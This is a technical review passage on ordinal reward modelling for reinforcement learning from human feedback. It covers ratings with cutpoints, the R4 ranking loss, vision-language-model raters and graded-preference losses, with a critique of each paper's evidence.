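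The log-odds between neighbours are a straight line in R that crosses zero at the cutpoint they share, as in an adjacent-category model.

White and colleagues write that each rating is most probable when R is at the midpoint of its interval, but this is true only of the numerator. In the table, "very bad" has a probability of 0.76 at its midpoint of 0.1 and 0.92 at R = 0, and "very good" mirrors it at the other end. The extreme ratings therefore pull the return to the ends of the scale, much as a 5 does in the ordered logit. The inner ratings peak at or very near their midpoints when k is 30, but not when k is small. At k = 1, "good" is most probable at R = 1, just as "very good" is.

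Although *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* criticizes this loss for ignoring the order of the ratings, order does affect it, because a single number R determines all the probabilities. For a segment with R = 0.1, the loss is 1.5 if the rating is "bad" and 19.5 if it is "very good".

The slope k(Bᵢ₊₂ − Bᵢ) is a bigger problem, because it depends on how wide the two categories are. Suppose 90% of segments are rated "bad", 5% "average" and 5% "good", with predicted returns spread evenly. The cutpoints are then 0.9 and 0.95, and with k = 30 the slope between the top two ratings is 3. Between R = 0.9 and R = 1, the odds of "good" against "average" change by a factor of only 1.35. The two rare ratings are therefore nearly interchangeable in the model, although they distinguish success from a near miss. In an ordinary adjacent-category model, the slope does not depend on how often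 people use a rating.

*Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) tests a variant that replaces the product with the squared distance from R to the middle of the category. The R² cancels again and the slopes stay the same, so the two formulas are identical when the categories have equal widths. When the widths differ, two neighboring categories are equally likely halfway between their midpoints, which is no longer the cutpoint. For example, if one category runs from 0 to 0.8 and the next from 0.8 to 1, the halfway point is 0.65, so the model predicts the higher rating for a segment at 0.7 even though it lies in the lower category.

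### Departures from maximum likelihood

An adjacent-category model is a reasonable choice, and one could fit it by maximum likelihood. The method instead sets the cutpoints, the scale of R and the constant k differently.

Maximum likelihood would pick the cutpoints that make the observed ratings most probable. Count matching ignores error in the ratings. In the example with k = 30, the model gives a segment at R = 0.5 a 38% chance of a rating other than "ok". If a large group of segments really is at R = 0.5, count matching moves the cutpoints until 38% of the group falls outside the "ok" interval, as though the segments differed. The advantages of count matching are that it takes little compute, keeps the cutpoints in order automatically, and gives an unused rating an interval of zero width instead of an infinite parameter.

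Min-max rescaling makes every segment's score depend on the highest and lowest returns. If nine of ten returns are spread between 0 and 10 and the tenth rises from 10 to 100, the nine end up in the lowest tenth of the scale. White and colleagues rescale over the whole set of rated segments, while Rose and colleagues rescale within each training batch, so the same segment can have a different R each time it appears.

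The constant k acts as an inverse noise scale. In the ordered logit, the learned rewards can grow until they fit the reliability of the ratings. Here R is confined to the range from 0 to 1, so k limits how confident the model can become. With five equal categories and k = 1, a segment at the very top of the scale has only a 26% predicted chance of being rated "very good". Yet Rose and colleagues recommend values near 1, after testing k from 0.1 to 10 on three simulated robots with two and six categories. With the original formula, k = 1 gave the highest average return in four of the six settings. In one of those four, the returns were 478 and 474, each with an uncertainty of about 138, so the tests give little basis for choosing k. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* used k = 30.

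### The first experiments

White and colleagues first used simulated raters that made no errors and divided the range of true returns into equal categories. They tested ratings against comparisons on two simulated robots, with 1,000 answers from the raters for the two-legged Walker and 2,000 for the four-legged Quadruped, and ran each condition ten times. On Walker, more categories helped, and ratings beat comparisons when there were five or six categories. On Quadruped, ratings beat comparisons with two or three categories but got worse with more. White and colleagues suspect that their evenly spaced cutpoints were a poor fit for Quadruped.

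In the next test, one author rated a simulated Cheetah on scales of two to eight categories. Three to seven categories gave better results than two or eight. The suggested reason is that a person can't attach a stable meaning to each category on a very long scale. The evidence is limited to one expert and three runs per scale.

The user study had 20 participants. Seven worked on Cheetah, seven worked on Swimmer, and six taught a one-legged Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order, using clips of one to two seconds. The rating scale had only two buttons, "good" and "bad", so the study provides no evidence about longer scales.

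Participants gave 14.03 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 comparisons. Each comparison involves two clips, so they got through more clips when comparing, about 17 a minute. In questionnaires, they said comparisons were more demanding and more discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally.

On Cheetah, policies learned from ratings performed about as well as those learned from comparisons, and on Swimmer they performed as well or better. One Cheetah participant's ratings produced a very poor policy. When White and colleagues plotted only the three best participants for each robot, ratings did better, but this is weak evidence because they chose those participants by their results. An expert's ratings also did better than the same expert's comparisons, in a single run of each.

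#### Changes to the loss and the policy

Later papers from the same group keep the rating formula and add to it. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* adds a regression loss, with learned weights that balance it against the original loss. The regression target grows with the logarithm of the rating summed over the segment's steps. With the paper's settings and a 50-step segment, ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become targets of about 0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.3. This spacing is fixed in advance, and most of the range lies between the two lowest ratings. With 2,000 simulated ratings and ten runs per setting, the combined loss consistently beat the original on six simulated robots. It also beat training on the true reward, but only with a suitable number of rating categories, and a developer without a true reward would have no direct way to find that number.

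Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, use the ratings again when training the policy. They fit a normal distribution to the segments in each category below the top one, and add a term meant to drive the policy away from these distributions, most strongly from the lowest-rated one. The method needs ratings rather than comparisons, because the loser of a comparison may still be good behaviour. However, it also treats a segment rated "good" as a failure to be avoided if the top category is "very good".

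Ordinary tuning can matter as much as the rating model. Rose and colleagues more than doubled the return on Cheetah with two rating categories, from 130 to almost 300, by replacing one activation function in the reward network with another. They describe their study as work in progress, but a gain this large from such a small change is a reason to be cautious when a new method beats the original.

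### Ranks in place of cutpoints

R4, the method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), uses no cutpoints. It draws one segment from each rating category, ranks the segments by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between each segment's rank and its rating. With three categories, the segments rated 0, 1 and 2 should have ranks 0, 1 and 2.

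Ordinary ranks change in whole-number jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, from an algorithm by Blondel and colleagues. At the smoothing setting that Kharyal and colleagues chose, soft ranks change gradually while two returns are close and become whole numbers once neighbouring returns differ by at least 1. Suppose the predicted returns are 1.2 for the "bad" segment, 1.0 for the "neutral" one and 3.0 for the "good" one. The soft ranks are 0.6, 0.4 and 2, and the loss is (0.6² + 0.6² + 0²)/3 = 0.24. Training lowers the predicted return of the "bad" segment and raises that of the "neutral" one.

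With only two categories, the loss depends on g, the better-rated segment's return minus the other's. The loss is ((1 − g)/2)² when g is between −1 and 1, 0 when g is above 1, and 1 when g is below −1. R4 thus turns ratings into comparisons across categories. Because the loss is constant below −1, a pair in badly wrong order produces no gradient, and only other draws can correct it. This limits the influence of a mistaken label but can also slow the correction of errors in the learned reward.

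#### What the theorem guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's set of solutions is complete and minimal. The proof assumes that people have a fixed true reward, that the reward model can represent it, and that ranks are exact. It also assumes that ratings contain no noise, so that each category covers its own range of true returns. Under these conditions, the loss is lowest for exactly the reward functions that put every higher-rated segment above every lower-rated one. This set is complete because it always includes the true reward, and minimal because it excludes every function that contradicts a rating. A second theorem relaxes the assumption of exact ranks. With five categories, each soft rank may be off by up to 0.39.

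The theorem shows that R4 doesn't rule out the true reward, but it gives no reason to expect training to find it. The set of solutions also contains functions that reverse the true order within every category or stretch the distance between two categories a hundredfold. A loss that counted the wrongly ordered pairs from different categories would have the same set of solutions.

#### Results with simulated and human ratings

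The best-controlled experiments train both methods on the same fixed set of simulated ratings and change only the loss. Over five runs on each of three tasks, R4 learned faster and had higher average returns. The paper's main text reports p < 0.03 for an advantage in either speed or final return on every task, but its appendix gives p-values of 0.040 and 0.053 for the two measures on Reacher, a robot-arm task.

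Kharyal and colleagues also compared R4 with the original method and three comparison-based methods while the agent was learning, on six simulated tasks. R4 had higher final returns than all four other methods on four tasks and learned faster than all of them on three. On the two Quadruped tasks, its final returns did not differ significantly from those of the original rating method. These experiments also gave R4 a feedback schedule with more questions early on, and finer categories for poor behaviour at the start. On the walking task, the original method ended at an average return of 77, whereas Rose and colleagues report 839 to 931 for it on Walker with 1,000 ratings and a different learning algorithm. The settings aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the original method's loss was not the only reason for its low return.

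Eight people took part in the human study. Each gave at least 100 ratings on one or both of two tasks and could choose the number of categories, which ranged from 4 to 12. With these ratings, R4 reached an average return of −28 on Reacher, compared with −45 for the original method (p = 0.005), and 1,410 on Hopper, compared with 724 (p = 0.006). R4's advantage therefore holds with real, inconsistent ratings, though the group was small.

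Some participants put only one segment in a category. R4 includes that segment in every draw, so a single rating can carry as much weight as dozens of ratings in a common category. This compensates for the imbalance between categories but makes a mistaken rating in a rare category more harmful.

### Do cutpoints squeeze rewards within a category?

Kharyal and colleagues object that the original loss pulls all segments with the same rating towards the middle of that rating's interval, which erases real differences between them. In their proof, the true reward places a segment slightly off the midpoint. Moving the segment to the midpoint lowers the loss, so the true reward doesn't minimize the loss.

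When ratings are noise-free and k is fixed, the loss tends to pull segments with the same rating to the same value. For example, with five equal categories and k = 30, every rater gives segments at 0.5 and 0.55 an "ok". The loss is 0.48 at 0.5 and 0.56 at 0.55, so a flexible network will move both segments to 0.5, the midpoint of the category. Segments with an extreme rating move to the end of the scale instead, and at k = 1 so do those rated "bad" or "good". The ordered logit also pulls segments in inner categories towards the middle of their category.

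*Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) describes related results for deep networks in general. When a classifier is trained for a very long time, its internal features for items in the same class converge to their average. In ordinal models with cutpoints, these class averages line up in order along a single direction.

The squeeze depends on k being fixed. At k = 300, moving the segment from 0.55 to 0.5 reduces the loss by only about 0.002, compared with 0.07 at k = 30. As k grows, every return inside the correct interval fits almost perfectly. A model that estimates its noise scale from noise-free ratings would move toward this large-k behavior, and the penalty on differences within a category would fade.

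Noise in the ratings makes it possible to estimate where a segment lies within its category. Suppose ratings follow the formula with k = 30. A segment at 0.5 then gets an "ok" 62% of the time and is as likely to get a "good" as a "bad". A segment at 0.58 is in the same interval, but it gets an "ok" 51% of the time, a "good" 40% and a "bad" only 6%. With many ratings of each segment, the best-fitting returns are 0.5 and 0.58, because any other values would predict the wrong frequencies. A well-specified threshold model benefits from noise in the same way.

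In practice, most segments have only one rating. A network that memorizes its training data will pull each segment towards the position that best fits that rating, but one that gives similar rewards to similar segments can pool their ratings and recover some of the differences. So how much squeezing occurs depends on the loss, the regularization and the amount of data.

With noise-free ratings, R4 avoids the squeeze only by leaving open the order within each category, which those ratings can't determine. With noisy ratings, Kharyal and colleagues show that its loss favours ranks close to each segment's average rating. R4 should then order segments correctly as long as truly better ones get higher ratings on average. This analysis is approximate because it treats each rank as free to take any value, although ranks within a draw depend on one another.

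The R4 noise experiment moved a share of the labels up or down by one category on an inverted-pendulum task. R4 with 80% of labels changed did about as well as the original method with 10% changed. The noise affected all segments in a category equally, however close they were to a cutpoint, so it carried no information about position within the category, whereas the errors in a threshold model do. The average rating also still rose with the true category, which is the condition R4 needs. The result counts against the original method, with its count-matched cutpoints and fixed k, but it leaves open how threshold models would have done, because the experiment did not include an ordered logit fitted by maximum likelihood.

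### Ratings from vision-language models

Some researchers have replaced the human rater with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro describe what a robot had achieved in an image or segment, then rate it, for example as "bad", "average" or "good". They prefer ratings to comparisons, partly because a comparison needs twice as much input and because the model tends to report a difference between two equally poor segments.

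Early in training, almost everything the robot does is bad, so some batches contain only one rating level and count matching can't produce useful cutpoints. Luu and colleagues therefore include every rating level in each batch and give rare ones more weight. They also replace the logarithmic loss with the total absolute difference between predicted and actual category probabilities, which equals 2(1 − Q), where Q is the predicted probability of the given rating. The new gradient is the logarithmic loss's gradient multiplied by 2Q, so ratings with low predicted probability have less influence.

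This second change helped most, and Luu and colleagues attribute the gain to its tolerance of wrong labels. Their printed formula makes that explanation doubtful because it omits k, which is equivalent to setting k = 1. With three equal categories, Q for a "good" rating then ranges only from 0.22 to 0.43, so the least plausible "good" rating would still have about half the weight of the most plausible one.

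With the same number of queries, Luu and colleagues' method outperformed both comparisons from the same model and other automatic rewards on six of seven task groups, over three runs each. On a real robot, it succeeded at opening a drawer 60% of the time, compared with 37% for training on a reward given only at the end of each demonstration. Using four rating categories worked worse than using two or three on both tasks where they varied the number.

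Luu and colleagues also had Gemini rate the same expert demonstrations ten times. Counting only "good" and "bad" labels, the ratings agreed with actual success or failure 90% of the time for sweeping an object into a hole, but only 65% for opening a drawer and 67% for a football task. The small variation between repetitions is a problem for a threshold model, because errors that recur in every repetition don't average out, although Luu and colleagues take it as reassuring.

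#### Accuracy on real robots

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 robot episodes with human-verified scores from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 points on average, and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85. A small model that Lee and colleagues trained on 45,000 scored episodes had the lowest average error, 0.67 points. In simulation, reward models with smaller errors led to better policies (r = 0.83).

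They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using either ratings from a model or a human's judgment of success or failure. Each result below comes from 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Lee and colleagues' model | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

The trained model did much better than Gemini on the monkey task. It had 10 successes, compared with 15 for human rewards, a difference that chance could easily produce. The ratings from 1 to 5 served directly as rewards, with equal steps between them. Lee and colleagues did not test whether learned cutpoints would do better.

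#### Sensitivity to wording

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, found errors that depend on how the task is worded. They took 2,390 robot episodes and wrote roughly nine paraphrases of each instruction, such as "after picking radish, place in pink bowl" for "pick radish, then place in pink bowl". They counted an episode as contradictory if one paraphrase led to a rating of 1 or 2 and another led to a rating of 4 or 5.

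When the paraphrases switched between describing an action and describing its goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory verdicts on 61% of episodes, GPT-5.1 on 30% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16%. The two models from Lee and colleagues did so on 9% and 11%. These rates depend partly on the number of paraphrases, since one odd rating is enough to count as a contradiction. Flash-Lite's verdict on any one paraphrase differed from its verdict on the original wording 26% of the time, and Sonnet's differed 5% of the time. The tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

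If a new wording lowered every rating by the same amount, the cutpoints could shift to match and the order of segments would stay the same. A wording that affects some segments more than others can change the order, and collecting more ratings under the same instruction doesn't remove the error. Jeung and colleagues found signs of this harm when they used the models to pick the best of several episodes. Among models with similar average error, those that more often gave contradictory ratings picked worse episodes. Developers who use such ratings can vary the wording and average the results, which turns at least part of the fixed error into random error, which a threshold model can handle.

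## What if people grade how much better one answer is?

In a graded comparison, a person says which of two responses is better and by how much. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses in HelpSteer2, choosing "slightly better", "better" or "much better" in either direction. Developers often collect such grades but make little use of them. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, report that Meta had four grades for the comparisons behind its Llama 3 models, but merged the top two in training and discarded pairs with the lower two.

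The plain Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use the grade. If d is the reward difference r(A) − r(B) and the person prefers A, the loss is −log σ(d), whether they grade A as slightly or much better.

### Losses with a fixed number for each grade

Afsharrad and colleagues describe three ways in which developers have modified this loss. The developers of Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, subtracted a margin m from the difference:

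margin loss = −log σ(d − m).

They tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". Wang, Bukharin and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the grade:

scaled loss = −m log σ(d), with m = 1, 2 or 3.

Apple's developers turned each grade into a probability p that A is the better response:

soft-label loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

Typical values of p are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, from the strongest grade to the weakest. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes d upwards at d = 1 and d = 3. For the plain loss, the push is 0.27 at d = 1 and 0.05 at d = 3.

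| Grade | Margin, d = 1 | Margin, d = 3 | Scaled, d = 1 | Scaled, d = 3 | Soft label, d = 1 | Soft label, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| Better | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| Much better | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Only the soft-label loss can reduce the difference d between two responses' rewards. This loss is lowest at d = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.10 for "slightly better" and 2.94 for the strongest grade, so it reduces any difference above that value. Under the other two losses, "slightly better" always pushes the rewards further apart, though less strongly than "much better" does.

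Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compare scaling to showing the model a strongly graded pair several times. Scaling changes what the reward measures when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people find A slightly better and 40% find B much better. The plain loss is lowest at d = 0.41, which favours A, the majority's choice. The scaled loss counts each vote for B three times, so its minimum is at d = −0.69, which favours B. A developer may want strong feelings to count for more, but the factor of three is then a value judgment rather than an estimate from the data.

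### Cutpoints on the reward difference

The threshold model for ratings also works for grades, with the reward difference d in place of the reward r. With three grades in each direction and a category for ties, there are six cutpoints:

ψ₋₃ < ψ₋₂ < ψ₋₁ < ψ₁ < ψ₂ < ψ₃.

A person calls the pair a tie if the perceived difference, which is d plus a logistic error, falls between ψ₋₁ and ψ₁, calls A slightly better between ψ₁ and ψ₂, and calls A much better above ψ₃. These three judgments have the probabilities

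P(tie) = σ(ψ₁ − d) − σ(ψ₋₁ − d)

P(A slightly better) = σ(ψ₂ − d) − σ(ψ₁ − d)

P(A much better) = 1 − σ(ψ₃ − d).

For example, let the cutpoints be ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and let A's reward exceed B's by 1.

| Judgment | Interval | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B much better | below −3 | 0.02 |
| B better | −3 to −1.5 | 0.06 |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.11 |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.20 |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.24 |
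| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.26 |
| A much better | above 3 | 0.12 |

Training adjusts the cutpoints along with the rewards, so nobody has to decide in advance how much larger the reward difference should be for "much better" than for "slightly better". In this model, the chance that the perceived difference exceeds m is σ(d − m), which is the probability that the margin loss maximizes. The margin loss therefore treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better", with a cutpoint that the developer chose. Because it has no upper cutpoint, it doesn't penalize large reward differences for answers graded only "slightly better".

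Afsharrad and colleagues also use the all-threshold loss, which adds up a penalty for each cutpoint. Their printed formula has an indexing error for positive grades. It asks d to lie below ψ₁ when the grade is "slightly better", which puts the pair in the interval for ties, and below ψ₃ when the grade is "much better". For a positive grade k, the loss that matches their probability model is

Σ over l ≤ k of −log σ(d − ψₗ) + Σ over l > k of −log σ(ψₗ − d).

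If the code contains the same mistake, ties and "slightly better" had identical losses in the experiments, so the results for this method would be a poor guide to how well it works.

### Older models of ties and grades

Afsharrad and colleagues present their method as the first principled framework for training reward models on graded preferences. The statistical model itself is decades old. In 1967, Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties by setting

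P(A beats B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + λe^(r(B))), with λ ≥ 1.

This equals σ(d − log λ), so it is the threshold model with cutpoints at −log λ and log λ. Glenn and David had published the version with normal errors in 1960. *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (Tutz, 1986) extended the approach to strength of preference, and *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) gave the model for any number of grades. The new element is the neural network that computes the rewards from text, though Liu, Pan and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that had already used Rao and Kupper's model for preferences between language-model responses.

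*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives an example with ties. When 303 students in Vienna were asked whether they would rather spend a semester in London or Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. A threshold model with normal errors, fitted to all pairs of six universities, puts London 0.43 above Paris and the cutpoints at ±0.153. It predicts 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% for no preference. The observed shares were 61%, 30% and 9%.

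Agresti's main example uses the full seven-level scale. Thirty secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in pairs, and the ordered logit put the cutpoints at ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40. The interval for a mild preference is 0.46 wide and the one for a moderate preference is 1.57 wide, a difference that evenly spaced margins would not capture. When the best ribbon is compared with the worst, the model predicts that 11.6 secretaries will strongly prefer the best, and 12 did.

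The same 30 people judged all ten pairs, so their answers may not be independent. Agresti examined this problem by fitting an adjacent-category model to 53 students' comparisons of three colas. The p-value for any difference among the drinks rose from 0.02 to 0.18 once the analysis allowed for dependence between one student's answers.

Davidson's 1970 model is the adjacent-category alternative for ties. It makes the chances of A and B winning proportional to e^(r(A)) and e^(r(B)), and the chance of a tie proportional to ν√(e^(r(A)) e^(r(B))), where ν sets how common ties are. If one drops the ties, the remaining comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as Butler and Whelan (2000) point out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. This isn't true of Rao and Kupper's model. With cutpoints at ±1 and d = 1, for example, A wins 50% of the time,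 B wins 12%, and the rest are ties. After dropping the ties, A has 81% of the wins, so fitting a Bradley-Terry model would give a difference of 1.43 instead of 1. Discarding ties therefore exaggerates reward differences if people do judge by cutpoints, though it preserves the order of the responses.

### Does it matter which answer comes first?

The cutpoints in the worked example are symmetric, meaning ψ₋ₖ = −ψₖ. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this must hold if swapping the two responses only reverses the direction of the judgment. Symmetry halves the number of cutpoints to estimate, from six to three on a seven-level scale.

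Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that asymmetric cutpoints could capture people's greater reluctance to give strong praise than strong criticism. But "A is much better than B" both praises A and criticises B, so this reluctance can't make the scale asymmetric unless it depends on position, for instance because people hesitate to praise whichever response they read first.

A simpler asymmetry is a bias towards the first or second answer. Agresti handles it with one extra parameter that shifts all the cutpoints equally. With the example cutpoints, two equally good answers each have a 38% chance of winning. Moving every cutpoint up by 0.1 changes the first answer's chance to 35% and the second's to 40%.

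Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found a gap of about this size, with annotators preferring the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The second response may have been fresher in annotators' minds, or stronger language models may have written more of the second responses. The individual helpfulness scores were skewed in the same direction, which fits either explanation if annotators also scored the responses in that order. Showing some pairs in both orders would distinguish these explanations, because a response's quality doesn't depend on its position.

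### Rewards that grow without limit

As with ratings, there is no finite best fit if every pair in the training data lies in the interval for its grade. In the worked example, a pair with d = 1 lies in the middle of the interval for "slightly better", but that grade has a probability of only 0.245. Multiplying all rewards and cutpoints by 10 raises the probability to 0.987, and larger multiples raise it further.

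Plain comparisons have the same weakness. Ford showed in 1957 that the Bradley-Terry model has finite estimates only if no group of items wins all its comparisons against the rest, a result that Butler and Whelan extend to ties and order effects. A football league meets this condition after enough matches. In HelpSteer2, each response is normally compared only with the other response to its prompt, so every winner is undefeated. If each response had its own freely fitted reward, the gap between each winner and its loser would grow without limit. The only constraint on this is that the network must give similar texts similar scores.

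To counter this growth, Afsharrad and colleagues use a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared cutpoints (a different λ from Rao and Kupper's). In their runs, both the cutpoints and the rewards settled when λ was 0.1 or 1. At 0.1, the cutpoints stayed level for long periods and then jumped, and the researchers excluded versions of the model saved during the jumps.

The penalty also affects where the cutpoints end up. Their training algorithm adds it to the loss of every batch, so it doesn't shrink as data accumulate. At λ = 1, the penalty on the six typewriter-ribbon cutpoints would be 13.2, while treating all seven judgments as equally likely gives a loss of only 1.95 per comparison. If the batch loss is an average over comparisons, as is usual, training could not settle on cutpoints this far apart, however well they described the raters.

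### Results on HelpSteer data

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models with seven to eight billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr) on HelpSteer2 and on its successor, HelpSteer3. They tested each reward model on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which both measure how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. This gives 12 settings for each loss, which the averages below weight equally.

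| Loss | RM-Bench average | RewardBench average | Settings won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.8% | 75.4% | 1 |
| Scaled | 62.0% | 76.8% | 2 |
| Soft label | 59.9% | 73.8% | 1 |
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 63.8% | 78.5% | 7 |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 60.1% | 75.1% | 0 |
| All-threshold | 60.7% | 75.3% | 1 |

The symmetric ordered logit has the best record, but at least one fixed-number loss beats it in each of the other five settings. The all-threshold loss also beats it in three of those five. The other two cutpoint methods do worse on average than margins or scaling, so learning the cutpoints evidently doesn't guarantee an improvement.

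Afsharrad and colleagues take the symmetric version's success as a sign that human preferences are symmetric, but the gap seems too large for that explanation. The asymmetric version can represent every symmetric solution and has only three more parameters, which should be easy to estimate from 8,677 training pairs. Yet it scores 3.5 points lower across the 12 settings. Training difficulties are a more likely cause, as are chance differences between runs, since each result comes from a single random seed.

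#### Predicting the grade

The benchmarks test only the direction of a preference. To test grades, Afsharrad and colleagues used 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2. For comparison, they froze the rewards of models trained with the three fixed-number losses and then fitted cutpoints. The first row of the table comes from the label shares that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report for the whole dataset.

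| Method | Exactly right | Within one level | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "tie" | about 22% | about 55% | about 1.4 |
| Scaled, cutpoints added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Margin, cutpoints added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft label, cutpoints added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Symmetric ordered logit | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |

The ordered logit clearly learned something about grades, although 29.7% is a modest gain over a constant guess. Afsharrad and colleagues also report about 55% exact accuracy and 85% within one level, but those figures are for HelpSteer3 validation data.

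They conclude that cutpoints fitted afterwards can't recover the grades. But all three of those models did worse than a constant guess, which points to a fault in the procedure. They fitted the cutpoints to the same pairs used to train the rewards, and a network that has partly memorised the answers produces unusually large differences in reward on those pairs. The margin model's exact accuracy was 29.2% on the training pairs and 16.1% on new ones. Cutpoints fitted to held-out pairs could at least match the constant guess, by making the interval for ties very wide. Comparing joint training with cutpoints fitted that way would show how much it adds.

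No individual annotator reported a tie in this dataset. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues wanted annotators to look for small differences, so they gave them no option to call two responses equal. A label of 0 means that annotators disagreed and their average rounded to zero, as with −1, −1 and 1. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues dropped these pairs from training. Judging by the size of their dataset, Afsharrad and colleagues kept them, so their tie interval covers pairs on which annotators disagreed.

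#### Large mistakes and noisy labels

With Llama trained on HelpSteer2, the symmetric model ranked 282 RewardBench pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. When the symmetric model was wrong, it scored the worse response higher by an average of 0.50, compared with 3.83 for Bradley-Terry. Afsharrad and colleagues see this as much better calibration. Some of the difference between these average gaps may come from the penalty, which shrinks the reward scale. Dividing each gap by the model's typical reward difference would remove that effect.

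In one of two tests with corrupted training labels, Afsharrad and colleagues also moved the symmetric model's labels up or down by one level at random. With every label moved, the RewardBench average was 84.6%, against 84.3% for clean labels. They describe this as robustness to systematic bias, but a biased rater errs in one direction, while shifts in both directions largely cancel out. The shifts also never reverse a preference. "Slightly better" becomes either a tie or "better", so the direction of the preference, which the benchmarks test, mostly survives.

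In the other test, they replaced labels with random ones. The average RewardBench score fell to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half, and 53.2% with all of them. They ran neither test on any other loss, so the results don't show whether cutpoints are more robust to noise than margins. The results also give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. Moving 75% of the labels gave 80.8%, nearly four points less than moving all of them, and many of the differences between losses are smaller than that.

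### Grades as shares of the population

Liu, Pan and colleagues instead interpret each grade as the share of the population that would prefer the response. "Slightly better" means 75%, and they propose saying so in the instructions for annotators. The grades on a five-level scale become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which are used as p in the soft-label loss.

The paper's only assumption is that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer A. If 80% of people prefer A, the assumption holds when 60% of annotators answer "better" and 40% answer "same", since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Individual annotators may be wrong as long as their errors cancel. The paper compares this to Francis Galton's report of a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was within a pound of the true weight.

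Under this assumption, finer scales make labels less noisy. In the example, a label's variance is 0.06, compared with 0.16 if annotators can only choose A or B. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer labels therefore lower the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise and is used to bound the error on new data.

In their experiments, a large reward model stood in for the population and supplied the share for each pair. They drew labels from these shares and trained two small language models on them, five times for each scale. For Llama, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% with two-way labels to 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. For Gemma, it rose from 82.4% to 85.8% with either finer scale. The labels satisfied the assumption by construction, so the experiments show how much finer labels help if it holds, but provide no evidence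 that human grades satisfy it. In another test with a fixed number of pairs, replacing some of them with ties improved accuracy on data like the training data but had no consistent effect on RewardBench.

Liu, Pan and colleagues object to Rao and Kupper's model because λ needs tuning, a five-level version would need more such numbers, and the probability of a tie is of no use in a reward model. Gradient descent learns the cutpoints, so tuning is no longer an obstacle. Training on tie labels requires the probability of a tie, even if nobody uses it afterwards.

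#### Telling the two readings apart

The cutpoint model assumes that a grade reflects the size of the difference one person perceives, and that the error has the same spread for every pair. The population reading assumes that grades are correct on average as estimates of how many people agree. If two answers differ only by a typing error, nearly everyone would prefer the clean one and call it slightly better. The average label is then about 0.75, but the share of people who prefer the clean answer is close to 1, so the population reading fails. The cutpoint model also fails, because it allows near-unanimity only when the reward difference is large compared with the error.

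The population reading and the cutpoint model differ when an answer divides people. If half of the annotators find A much better and half find B much better, the average label and the share who prefer A are both 0.5, as the population reading requires. A cutpoint model with one reward for everybody would have to set d = 0. With the example cutpoints, each of the two extreme judgments would then be only 5% likely.

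A more general test would have one group of people simply choose between A and B and another group grade the same pairs. Under the population reading, the average label should equal the share choosing A. With symmetric cutpoints, it should be closer to one half than that share, if the error is equally large in both tasks. For a pair on which 90% choose A, d is 2.2. On a five-level scale with cutpoints at ±1 and ±3, the average label would be 0.76, compared with 0.90 under the population reading. A few hundred judgments of each kind on one such pair would be enough to distinguish these predictions.

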